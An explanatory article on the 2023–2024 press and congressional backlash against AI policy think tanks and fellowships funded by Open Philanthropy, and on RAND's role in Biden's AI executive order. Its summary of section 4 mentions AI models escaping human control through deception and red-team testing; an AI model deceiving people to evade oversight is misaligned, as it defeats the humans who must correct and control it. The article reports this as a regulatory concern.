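# The 2023–2024 backlash in the press and Congress against AI policy groups funded by effective altruists

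## Who paid for AI policy staff and research in Washington

From October 2023, journalists and then members of the US Congress described the foundation Open Philanthropy as the source of a hidden campaign to influence American policy on artificial intelligence (AI). The foundation paid for research at Washington think tanks, for advocacy groups, and for the salaries of technology specialists working in Senate offices and federal agencies. Critics connected the money to effective altruism, a movement known for worrying about AI disasters, and feared that it was drawing lawmakers' attention away from harms AI was already causing. The fellowships, think tanks and advocacy groups that took the money denied that anyone had bought their advice. The episode also raises the question of whether the attacks pushed these groups to present AI safety as a way for the United States to stay ahead of China.

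### Effective altruism and catastrophic risk

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. It took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers at Oxford. Many early followers gave to global health charities, such as those handing out malaria nets, because researchers had estimated how many lives a donation saves.

Part of the movement then applied the same reasoning to disasters that could kill everyone. Such a disaster would also prevent every later generation from living, so even a small cut in its probability might be worth a great deal. Future AI systems might cause one by pursuing goals their makers never intended, or by helping someone build a biological weapon. Since few people were working on the problem, an extra dollar or researcher should do more good there than in a crowded field. The argument's weak point is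 the probability of such a disaster, which nobody can measure the way they can measure deaths from malaria. People who accept the argument call the danger catastrophic risk, meaning mass death or human extinction from advanced AI, rather than present harms such as bias or loss of privacy.

Effective altruism's best-known donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who said he had gone into finance to give the money away. FTX collapsed in November 2022 with billions of dollars in customer deposits missing, and a year later a New York jury convicted him of fraud. The fraud had no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, but it gave outsiders a reason to distrust the movement's judgement and its rich patrons. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* introduced effective altruism to readers as the movement that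 the "disgraced" Bankman-Fried had made famous.

### The foundation and its grants

Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Politico put Moskovitz's fortune at nearly $19 billion and reported financial and personal ties between the foundation and the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. The foundation's staff investigate and recommend grants. Much of the money then comes from Good Ventures, the couple's own foundation, so the same grant often appears in two public databases. Open Philanthropy has also supported the EA movement directly. *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2021)* records $7.5 million for one of the movement's central organisations.

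Open Philanthropy made its largest grant in Washington in January 2019, well before the public argument over AI. It gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank on technology and national security. According to the grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the foundation thought that national-security officials cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing by itself to prevent accidents or arms races, and that well-informed advice could correct this. It also worried that a new think tank might draw attention to AI and so bring on heavy regulation, which it wrote "could be premature and might be harmful at this time". The foundation was thus more hesitant about regulation in 2019 than later coverage suggested, including Politico's account of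 a long-running effort to steer Washington toward rules on catastrophic risk.

The table sets the sums that Politico printed beside those in the funder's own records.

| Recipient and date | Funder's records | Politico | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, January 2019 | $55,000,000 | $55 million | Launch of the centre |
| CSET, January and August 2021 | $8,000,000 and $38,920,000 | $42 million | General support |
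| Center for a New American Security, October 2020 | $116,744 | No sum | Paul Scharre's projects on AI and security |
| First technology policy fellows, January 2022 | $2,869,940 | Nearly $3 million | Training and placements in AI or biosecurity policy |
| Center for a New American Security, July 2022 | $5,149,398 | No sum | AI policy and governance |
| Center for AI Safety, November 2022 | $5,160,000 | $5.2 million | General support |
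| RAND, April 2023 | $5,500,000 | $5.5 million | Fellowships and research on emerging technology |
| RAND, May 2023 | $14,000,000 | $10 million | Biosecurity |

Most of Politico's figures are correct, and the two that differ from Open Philanthropy's grant listings are lower. The $42 million for CSET matches CSET's own 2021 announcement, which put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 above $100 million. Open Philanthropy lists two grants to CSET that year, $8 million in January and $38.92 million in August, for a total of $46.92 million. For RAND's biosecurity work, Open Philanthropy lists $14 million, compared with Politico's $10 million, and does not explain the difference. The most likely reason is a later top-up, because the foundation revises its grant pages in place. An earlier version of Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* listed $4,816,710,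 while the current version lists $5,149,398 and notes that the amount changed in April 2024. An old news story may therefore differ from today's database even if its figures were correct when it was published.

The grants in the table add up to about $135 million, and CSET received three quarters of it. Nearly all of CSET's funding came from Open Philanthropy, according to Politico. RAND, a research organisation that grew up after the Second World War advising the military, was much less dependent on it. In 2023 RAND had nearly 2,000 employees and more than $350 million in annual revenue, according to Jordan Schneider in *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, an interview with its chief executive. Open Philanthropy's two gifts to RAND in spring 2023 came to around 5 percent of one year's revenue. Losing the donor would have threatened CSET's existence but ended only a programme or two at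 RAND.

That chief executive, Jason Matheny, also founded CSET. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2019 that it would have to reconsider its support for CSET if he left. He left in 2021 for the Biden White House, but the foundation gave CSET its second-largest grant that August. After he moved to RAND, the foundation let him decide how to spend its gifts there. He put the April 2023 money into a policy training programme and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. Politico described the same gift as money to research "potential risks from advanced AI". That is the foundation's name for the programme area that covers its AI grants, and it is narrower than the purpose on the grant page. Open Philanthropy records that a further gift to RAND, of $10.5 million in October 2023, went partly to a new centre for China studies.

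The Center for AI Safety is a research and advocacy nonprofit that organised a public statement in May 2023 on the "risk of extinction from AI". After the grant in the table, Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* lists another $4.0 million in 2023. The last payment on that list was $1.87 million, enough for about a year of operations, in Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*. The foundation gave no reason there for ending its support. The Politico story appeared the same month, but the timing doesn't establish why the support ended.

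### How a privately paid fellowship works

The grant that drew the most attention, for the Horizon Fellowship, was among the smallest. Open Philanthropy first advertised the programme in 2021 as the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship. It was renamed after its organisers set up the Horizon Institute for Public Service as a separate nonprofit in 2022. Fellows are technology specialists who work in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks and receive their salaries through the institute.

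In its first call for applicants, Open Philanthropy sought people with an interest or expertise in the "long-term societal impacts" of AI, biosecurity and related technologies, and expected most to have no policy experience. Applicants sent essays and, for think tank posts, a writing sample, and staff reviewed these with outside advisers. The current process also includes interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test, according to *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a notice reposted by Binghamton University's careers office.

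Successful applicants then trained part-time for about eight weeks in 2022, including one weekend in Washington, to learn how government works and how to write for officials. Those bound for Congress instead trained full-time for three weeks with a partner organisation. After training, fellows approached possible hosts. The programme made introductions and coached them for interviews, and each host decided whom to accept. Finalists who found no host left the programme.

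Placements last six or twelve months, with a possible second term. Open Philanthropy paid some of the first fellows directly and others through a think tank or partner. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000 (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023). He also said that the fellow and the host decide what the fellow works on, and that Horizon refuses donors who want particular policy outcomes. According to Horizon's current notice, only the host supervises and directs the fellow. These are the programme's own descriptions, although Senate rules also treat the senator's office as the supervisor.

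In its call for applications, Open Philanthropy told congressional applicants to expect to draft legislation, prepare hearings and educate members on technology. Only two of the 15 fellows it lists for 2022 went to Congress, both on the Senate side. Three went to federal agencies and ten to outside organisations, including the Brookings Institution, the Carnegie Endowment and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital civil-liberties group. More fellows from later cohorts went to Congress. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counts nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

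Politico cited the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as allowing nonprofits to pay fellows both in agencies and on Capitol Hill, but the Act deals mainly with temporary assignments to federal agencies. In a senator's or representative's own office, each chamber's rules govern fellowships day to day.

Under the Senate Ethics Committee's *Guide for Administrators* (2021), a Senate office may take a fellow if the supervising senator decides that the programme is primarily for the fellow's educational benefit. The office files a report when the fellow arrives, every quarter, and when the fellow leaves. After 90 days of full-time work, the fellow must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct, according to the committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*. The House Ethics Committee applies a similar educational test. It also wants the sponsor to be unaffiliated with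 the office and willing to confirm its sponsorship in writing.

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, has found two weaknesses in this system. The Senate requires supervisors to report who pays a fellow and how much, but the House does not, according to POGO's *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*. Both chambers also restrict fellows from work that touches their sponsor's interests, but POGO's *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* argues that enforcement is poor. The Senate's wording refers to the interest of "the individual company or industry providing such funding", which fits a defence contractor lending an engineer much better than a philanthropic foundation, since a foundation may hold strong views on a bill and stand to earn nothing from it. Much of the later quarrel over Horizon was about whether such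 views count as an interest.

### Why Congress wanted the help

Private funders were paying for scientists to work on Capitol Hill long before Open Philanthropy did. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent fellows to Congress since 1973, and a newer programme, TechCongress, places technologists there. Open Philanthropy named both as models for its own scheme. It reported that about 100 offices sought one of 30 AAAS congressional fellows in 2019, and that each TechCongress fellow received seven offers on average in 2020.

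Congress had closed its own technology advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995, and technical specialists could earn far more in industry. While recruiting for CSET in 2019, Zwetsloot also saw that people who knew the technology had never worked in policy, so employers found it safer to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. As head of Horizon, he had an interest in describing a shortage, but Politico found that critics of the network also attributed its growth largely to Washington's lack of staff with technical expertise.

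ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the shortage of specialist staff urgent. By the autumn of 2023, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer was holding closed forums on AI with company heads and researchers, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed licences for companies that work on advanced AI. The White House was preparing the executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October. A specialist who came free of charge was valuable to any office in those months, whatever the donor's motives. The critics' alarm had some basis, because a few fellows could matter more than they would have in a well-staffed Congress.

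### What grant records can establish

Grant records establish that Open Philanthropy paid these organisations, and they list the dates, approximate amounts and declared purposes of the grants. The foundation published most of these grants on its own website, and CSET named its main funder in a press release, which is relevant to the charge of secrecy.

Horizon's funding is harder to trace. Open Philanthropy's spokesman would not tell Politico how much the foundation had spent on the fellows beyond the first $3 million. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, lists $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023, a figure the Washington Examiner also reports. It lists another $6.5 million in 2022 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money for many wealthy clients, so the entry does not identify the original donor. The Senate's disclosure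 rule might not reveal Horizon's donors either, because it covers the source of a fellow's pay, and an office could apparently answer "Horizon" without mentioning who funds Horizon.

Even complete funding records can't show whether the money changed anyone's advice. CSET told Politico that it had "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations, and RAND said that its guidelines prevent funders from influencing its analysis. An institute would be expected to say this whether or not it deferred to its funders. In the interview with Schneider, Matheny said of the government clients who commission RAND's work, "they own the question. We own the results." A donor might likewise affect what Washington hears without changing any findings, by paying for more work on one question than on another.

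Before it funded CSET, Open Philanthropy praised Matheny as unusually attentive to the risks of new technology and believed that he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible. When a foundation picks people who already agree with it, their agreement afterwards is not evidence that it changed their minds. Finding out whether funding influenced experts would require comparing what they advised before and after they received it, or comparing them with similar experts who never received any.

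## Press reports on the funded fellows and the movement behind them

Open Philanthropy had listed most of these grants on its website for months or years before Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon turned them into a political story. His investigation of 13 October 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, named the offices where Horizon fellows worked.

Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer relied on three senators for AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and the Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who was promoting the licensing plan with Josh Hawley, had a Horizon fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Bordelon also found current or former fellows at the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Departments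 of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

He cited documents and interviews, but much of his material was public. Horizon listed placements and biographies on its website, and photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI that September showed at least two fellows, from the offices of Rounds and Heinrich. The least public item was an email that Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, sent on 19 April 2023 to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by eBay's Pierre Omidyar. Alstott attached a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI and wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff of both parties. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it "off the public internet". RAND confirmed the email and said the plan was not yet final. The email is good evidence of quiet advocacy by someone at a funded think tank, but Alstott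 was not a Horizon fellow.

Bordelon also found an Open Philanthropy recruiting document, last updated in August 2022. The foundation described suitable candidates in it as people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks" and in the long-term effects of technology. It also said it valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview. By October 2023 the wording about shared interests no longer appeared on Horizon's fellowship page. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, and Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said that neither organisation screened applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk.

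That denial is narrower than it sounds. The programme's first application form, in 2021, included a question about how the applicant's plans fitted Open Philanthropy's goals, and in 2022 the organisers told applicants that they were looking for sufficient agreement with the foundation's priorities in AI and biosecurity. A person can think catastrophic risk is worth studying and still doubt that it is large, so the organisers may well have accepted sceptics. But a programme that prefers people interested in catastrophic risk will send Congress more staff who consider the subject important, even if nobody asks them what they believe. The deletion itself proves little, because Horizon had become a separate organisation by then and had its own reasons to rewrite the page.

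Bordelon's sources charged that the funding was hidden, that the people behind it stood to profit, and that talk of catastrophe was drawing attention away from harms AI was already causing. Later accounts often treated these charges as one, but each needs different evidence. A donor may disclose every grant and still profit from the resulting law, or may have nothing to gain and still take up time that Congress would have spent on biased software.

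### Whether the funder stood to profit

Tim Stretton, who directs congressional oversight work at the watchdog POGO, gave Bordelon the principle behind the charge of self-interest. Fellows, he said, should not work on issues where the organisation funding them has specific policy interests, and should not draft bills or brief lawmakers where its backers could gain. Applied to Horizon, the argument runs as follows:

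1. Open Philanthropy has ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.
2. The fellows it pays for help to write AI law.
3. Licensing, the main proposal at the time, would favour those two companies.
4. So the funding is improper.

The foundation's ties to Anthropic and OpenAI are real, but only some of them could make anyone money. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive and by 2023 its director of AI strategy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has acknowledged a financial interest in both companies through her. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the foundation's work on AI policy, was one of Anthropic's four board members, though Levine said he held no financial interest in it. Bordelon also listed a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, that OpenAI's Sam Altman led in 2016, but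 that deal gave Moskovitz no stake in OpenAI.

Levine said Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 was "to support work on AI safety, not an equity investment". OpenAI was then a nonprofit, so the grant bought no shares, but his description of its purpose was incomplete. In its own write-up, Open Philanthropy (2017) called the money general support and expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership that would give it influence over OpenAI. Karnofsky would join the company's board and help oversee its safety and governance work. Critics of the foundation worried that OpenAI would gain influence over it through the same relationship.

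Moskovitz told Politico that any returns from Anthropic would go "entirely" back into his philanthropy. If he keeps that promise, Anthropic's financial success would greatly benefit his causes but not him personally.

The claim that fellows were helping to write AI law rested on weaker evidence. Bordelon wrote that they "appear to be taking direct roles", citing the photographs and Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* page, which listed "drafting legislation" among a congressional fellow's duties. Almost any Capitol Hill fellowship could list the same duty. The offices gave him these answers.

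| Office | Fellow's field | Reply to Politico |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Blumenthal | AI | Would not say whether the fellow worked on licensing; the senator makes his own decisions |
| Sen. Heinrich | AI | The senator decides policy, and senior staff always supervise the fellow |
| Sen. Young | Biosecurity | The fellow has "limited involvement in AI policymaking" |
| Sen. Rounds | AI | No reply |
| House Science Committee | AI | The fellow works under the direction of policy staff |
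| Senate Commerce Committee | AI | The fellow, since hired as permanent staff, worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act |

Nobody in these replies denied that fellows worked on AI policy, as an AI specialist in Heinrich's office would be expected to do. But Bordelon did not identify any bill or clause that a fellow had written or changed. A senator's assurance that he makes his own decisions doesn't show that fellows had no influence, because staff influence a senator mostly by choosing which options he sees.

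Supporters and critics of licensing disagreed about which companies it would burden. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Bordelon that a licensing system would entrench the few companies able to meet its requirements. Levine replied that rules aimed at the most advanced models would fall on companies with "vast resources" and spare start-ups, because their systems are less dangerous. Each has a point, but about different companies. A small developer that never approached the threshold for a licence would avoid the burden and might benefit, but one that hoped to catch up with OpenAI would need a licence just as it became a serious rival.

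The companies disagreed about licensing. Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote in June 2023 that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Several people at funded think tanks supported licensing, including Alstott, Jason Matheny at RAND and Paul Scharre at the Center for a New American Security. Their support for a policy that Clark had publicly opposed is some evidence against the claim that they were working for Anthropic's profits.

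Whether the arrangement was improper depends on the standard used. It was improper by Stretton's standard, whatever any fellow did, because nobody disputes that Open Philanthropy cared how Congress regulated AI. By that standard, many fellowships funded by donors with a cause but no investments would also be improper. If only financial interests count, the relevant ones are Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic and Karnofsky's interest through his wife, both a step removed from the fellows, whom Horizon selected and senators supervised. The House Ethics Committee requires that such programmes "do not give undue advantage to special interest groups", but this rule does not settle whether a foundation with a cause is a special interest group. A conflict of interest can exist without anyone acting on it. On the public evidence, this one justified disclosure and keeping fellows at some distance from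 licensing bills, but the evidence did not show that anyone had acted to enrich the companies.

### Fellows paid by the technology companies

When Bordelon asked about conflicts of interest, Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed to older fellowships, including the AAAS programme. That comparison became less reassuring seven weeks later, on 3 December, when Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for six new AAAS fellows working on AI in Congress. Two of the six were in the offices of Heinrich and Rounds, which already had Horizon fellows. The others worked for the Senate Banking Committee and for Senators Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly.

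Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised its chief executive as well as OpenAI, had proposed the scheme to the head of AAAS over dinner in July and then asked friends at the companies for money. The fellows were in place by October. AAAS said the five companies supplied roughly 35 percent of the funding and had no say in who became a fellow or where they worked. Horizon had offered much the same defence. Horizon itself had contributed $150,000, which Zwetsloot described as "leftover general funds".

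Stretton, to his credit, objected on the same ground as before, comparing the arrangement to large banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee. His principle fits the AAAS case better than it fits Horizon, because the AAAS donors sold AI products, or the chips that run them, and would have to obey whatever Congress passed. If OpenAI could influence a licensing bill through Senate staff, the AAAS arrangement was a more direct route than a foundation that had given OpenAI a grant six years earlier.

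A third fellowship, TechCongress, had avoided part of the problem. Its founder, Travis Moore, told Bordelon that it no longer took corporate money and that an applicant who wanted to work only on AI was "a red flag". Horizon, by contrast, deliberately recruits specialists in AI and biotechnology. This makes its fellows more useful to an office drafting an AI bill, but also concentrates them on the subjects its first funder cares about most.

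### Whether the money was hidden

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that routing the money through Horizon suggested an attempt to hide its source. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC using a nominally independent foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in Congress. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Bordelon that "it's all kind of hidden."

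This was wrong about the first fellows, because Open Philanthropy had published all 15 names and placements, and had listed the sum on a separate grant page. The connection was harder for colleagues in a Senate office to see, since the title "Horizon fellow" does not include Open Philanthropy's name.

Levine also stressed that the two organisations were separate. Even before Horizon was a legal entity, he said, Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role" in screening, training or placing fellows, because Zwetsloot's team did that work as consultants. Zwetsloot gave The Chronicle of Philanthropy the same account. Yet Open Philanthropy had advertised the programme in its own name and kept a say in whether a fellowship would continue for a second term. It also called the participants Open Philanthropy fellows, so outsiders could reasonably have thought that they were.

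The charge of secrecy is stronger for the years after Horizon became independent. Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's budget still came from Open Philanthropy. The following month he told The Chronicle that Open Philanthropy had provided grants to launch Horizon, which now had to raise money widely. The magazine named two other supporters, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. The two largest gifts Grantable lists for 2024, $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable, again came through intermediaries, so the original donors are unknown.

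Open Philanthropy had also become less open about personal connections. Its 2017 write-up of the OpenAI grant disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, then a researcher at OpenAI and later Anthropic's chief executive. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, the foundation generally stopped publishing such disclosures that August and removed most of the old ones, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. Staff must still declare relationships internally before a grant goes ahead. The foundation left the OpenAI disclosure online, so it had itself disclosed the most awkward tie in Bordelon's story. Readers can't check later grants in the same way.

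### Present harms and the "culture clash"

Raji and Venkatasubramanian were more concerned about Congress's attention than about the accounting. Raji listed bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy as problems that lawmakers might neglect while they worried about extinction. Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said Congress might not manage both because it loses interest in technology quickly. People in Washington, he said, felt that "we get one shot". RAND's spokesman replied that analysts could and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. Analysts can do that, but Venkatasubramanian's concern was the limited time Congress has for legislation.

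Bordelon returned to the subject on 30 December 2023 with a long feature, *When Silicon Valley's AI warriors came to Washington*, which also circulated under the title *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. This time he wrote mostly about effective altruists as people. He compared their fervour to that of religious converts and reported that some observers considered the movement a cult, a word that Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, used on the record. Other sources described a group house in Northwest Washington and polyamory among effective altruists.

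More than half a dozen sceptical researchers spoke to Bordelon for the feature, several of them anonymously because they feared losing money from funders linked to effective altruism. One called the movement's arrival "an epic infiltration". Their fear is some evidence of how much the foundation mattered in a small field like biosecurity. But readers can't judge what an unnamed source saw, or whether the source had lost a grant to the people under discussion. Bordelon also wrote that "hundreds of millions of EA dollars" had financed the network of staff in Congress and the agencies. The known grants for Horizon and its predecessor total about $21 million through 2023, even including money whose original donor is unknown. The larger sum makes sense only if it also covers think tanks and other grantees.

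Connell made the most specific allegation that money had changed what experts worked on. She said that while she was at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, her superiors pressed researchers to present issues as catastrophic, explicitly to win more grants from Open Philanthropy. The centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats "long predated" the foundation's first grant in 2016 and that Open Philanthropy had not funded it to work on existential risks. This doesn't fully answer her allegation, since a centre can have worked on pandemics for years and still change its emphasis to suit a donor. Bordelon quoted no internal emails or grant proposals, which might settle the question.

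Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, told Bordelon that it was a mistake to read the foundation's priorities as "a dismissal of all other research". He said people had also called its work on pandemics speculative until COVID arrived. The comparison supports preparing for rare disasters, but it doesn't fully answer critics who asked for evidence, because pandemics had killed millions before 2020 and no AI system had caused anything comparable. Berger accepted that data on such events is limited "because they haven't happened yet", and that experts genuinely disagreed.

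Samuel Hammond, an economist at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation and an ally of the movement, said of those who accused it of distracting Congress, "I think those people are full of it." He thought Washington could deal with near-term and existential risks together. But he also called questions about racial bias in facial recognition a "major distraction" from regulating AI, which is close to the attitude Raji feared.

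Only some of the members of Congress whom Bordelon quoted had taken up the message. Senators Mitt Romney and Maggie Hassan said at a September hearing that they feared AI. Representative Valerie Foushee, a Democrat from North Carolina, dismissed extinction as a distraction "pulled from the world of science fiction", and Senator Cory Booker talked about résumé-screening software. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, complained that very few people who came to him about AI asked for rules on biased facial recognition. His remark is the best evidence in the feature for crowding out, because it describes what people lobbied him about.

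The critics also had access to Congress. Fortune (2023) reported that Schumer's forums had 165 guests over nine sessions that autumn, and Raji was one of them. Public Citizen, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups held a briefing on civil rights in late September, which Booker attended. To show that the funded groups' agenda had displaced work on bias or privacy, someone would have to find a bill on either subject that lost its sponsor or its hearing as a result. Congress had also failed for years to pass a general privacy law before any Horizon fellow arrived.

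### Two sets of critics, and how the story spread

Raji and Venkatasubramanian wanted Congress to regulate AI systems already in use, while other critics wanted it to regulate less. Bordelon described one such group, the "effective accelerationists", who were led by investors such as Marc Andreessen and opposed plans to slow or control the technology. Companies that released their models openly also had a commercial reason to object, because some effective altruists wanted to restrict open release. Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, told reporters that open-source developers suspected "a cabal to kill open-source AI".

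The two groups could agree that licensing would help the largest companies, but they agreed on little else. Andreessen's side would have considered it a victory if Congress had dropped licensing, but Raji would still have wanted rules on bias.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a former effective altruist, told Bordelon that many in the movement think "fewer players who are more carefully watched is safer". Someone with that view might support rules that protect OpenAI from competition without wanting to make OpenAI richer. The political scientist Ian Bremmer made a similar point to VentureBeat in January 2024, warning against assuming that only "cynical business calculations" lay behind the push to keep advanced models secure.

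Other writers were less careful about motive. Four days after the October investigation, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune's newsletter, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", although the foundation had published the first fellows' placements. *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies*, a post on the finance blog Naked Capitalism, went further, claiming that the foundation's money was "being laundered" through Horizon and that the whole effort served to protect Silicon Valley's profits. The post relied on an unnamed "surveillance state insider" for its account of the motive and dismissed the denials in Politico's article as "protests of innocence".

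The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, attributed the activities Politico had reported to a "left-wing billionaire-backed" organisation. That description fits Moskovitz's donations to Democrats better than it fits the fellows' placements in the offices of Republicans Rounds and Young. A later conservative attack, Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, accused the movement of building a fake grassroots campaign to win over the right. By then, critics who thought "safety" was a cover for censorship had joined those who had earlier complained that the network ignored civil rights.

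These articles retold Politico's investigation to more readers but added hardly any evidence. Lazzaro and The New American, a conservative magazine, even repeated Politico's doubtful claim that the 1970 personnel law covers fellows on Capitol Hill.

VentureBeat did new interviews, which were more mixed than the Politico feature. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, which competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, rejected the idea that language models threaten human existence. Marek Posard, a sociologist at RAND, said that effective altruism was not "particularly helpful" for AI policy, which at least shows that a RAND researcher could say so in public. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, objected to the suggestion that anyone had duped officials. He said the Pentagon had been working on AI risks long before effective altruists "stumbled into Washington policymaking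 circles". His company took no philanthropic money, so he had less reason than the funded groups to defend effective altruists, but he did have his own Pentagon record to defend.

On 6 November 2025, two years after Bordelon's investigation, Robert Schmad of the Washington Examiner published an article about Horizon. It reused Stretton's 2023 quotation and the claim about the 1970 law, but its new material concerned export controls, the US limits on selling advanced chips to China. Schmad found two fellows' profiles on Horizon's website that mentioned the controls. One fellow had done work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other had studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Both received offers to stay in government.

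Schmad also came closer than Bordelon had to linking a fellow to a particular bill. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. While the fellow was there, his office had also worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia and China. Banks's office did not answer when Schmad asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Horizon said that fellows' work was "entirely driven by their host organization", and a source close to it said that some fellows were sceptical of export controls. A senator from Indiana would probably have been tough on China without a fellow's influence, so showing what the fellow contributed would require drafts of the bill or testimony from someone who worked on it.

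## Press reports on RAND and President Biden's AI executive order

In mid-December 2023, two months after his first investigation, Bordelon reported in Politico that RAND researchers had helped write parts of the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October. In his October story, he had not been able to point to a clause that any Horizon fellow had written. This time the clauses were public, as was a list of proposals that the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott had given a Senate subcommittee six weeks before the signing.

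### What section 4 required of developers

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) runs to 36 pages in the Federal Register, and much of it deals with workers, privacy, civil rights and immigration. Section 4, on safety and security, takes up about eight pages. Its main requirements applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that are good at seriously dangerous tasks or that someone could easily modify to be. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception.

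The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from these companies. The reports had to cover any current or planned training, how the companies protected it, who held a finished model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), and how the companies guarded those weights against theft. They also had to include the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful.

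There was no agreed measure of how dangerous a model was, so until Commerce settled on a definition, the order used the amount of computing that went into training to decide which models it covered. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic), or more than 10²³ if they learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report their location and capacity. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that size would need a million seconds, or about 12 days, to train a model at the 10²⁶ threshold, and longer in practice because clusters never run at their theoretical maximum.

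The order based these demands on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It required companies only to provide information. A company whose model did badly in a test had to tell the government, but section 4 gave officials no power to stop the model's release.

Two other parts of section 4 are relevant to the comparison with RAND. One required the Commerce Department to propose rules making American cloud companies report foreign customers who used their servers to train large AI models. The other required the White House science office to write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a dangerous virus.

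### The recording and the drafts

Bordelon had obtained a recording of an internal RAND meeting from the week before the signing. The Washington Examiner later quoted Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, telling staff on the recording that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due from the White House the following week. Politico also reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked on section 4 in particular. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas repeated these findings in a letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) released the following September.

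The recording is good evidence that Matheny believed RAND had contributed to the order and was pleased about it. It is weaker evidence of how much RAND contributed, since a chief executive talking to his own staff has every reason to make their work sound important. Cruz wrote in his letter that Matheny "openly admitted" helping to draft the order. But Matheny was speaking at a private meeting, and in the sentence the Examiner quotes, he claimed only that RAND's analyses had informed the order. The more serious claim, about drafts, depends on Politico's reporting.

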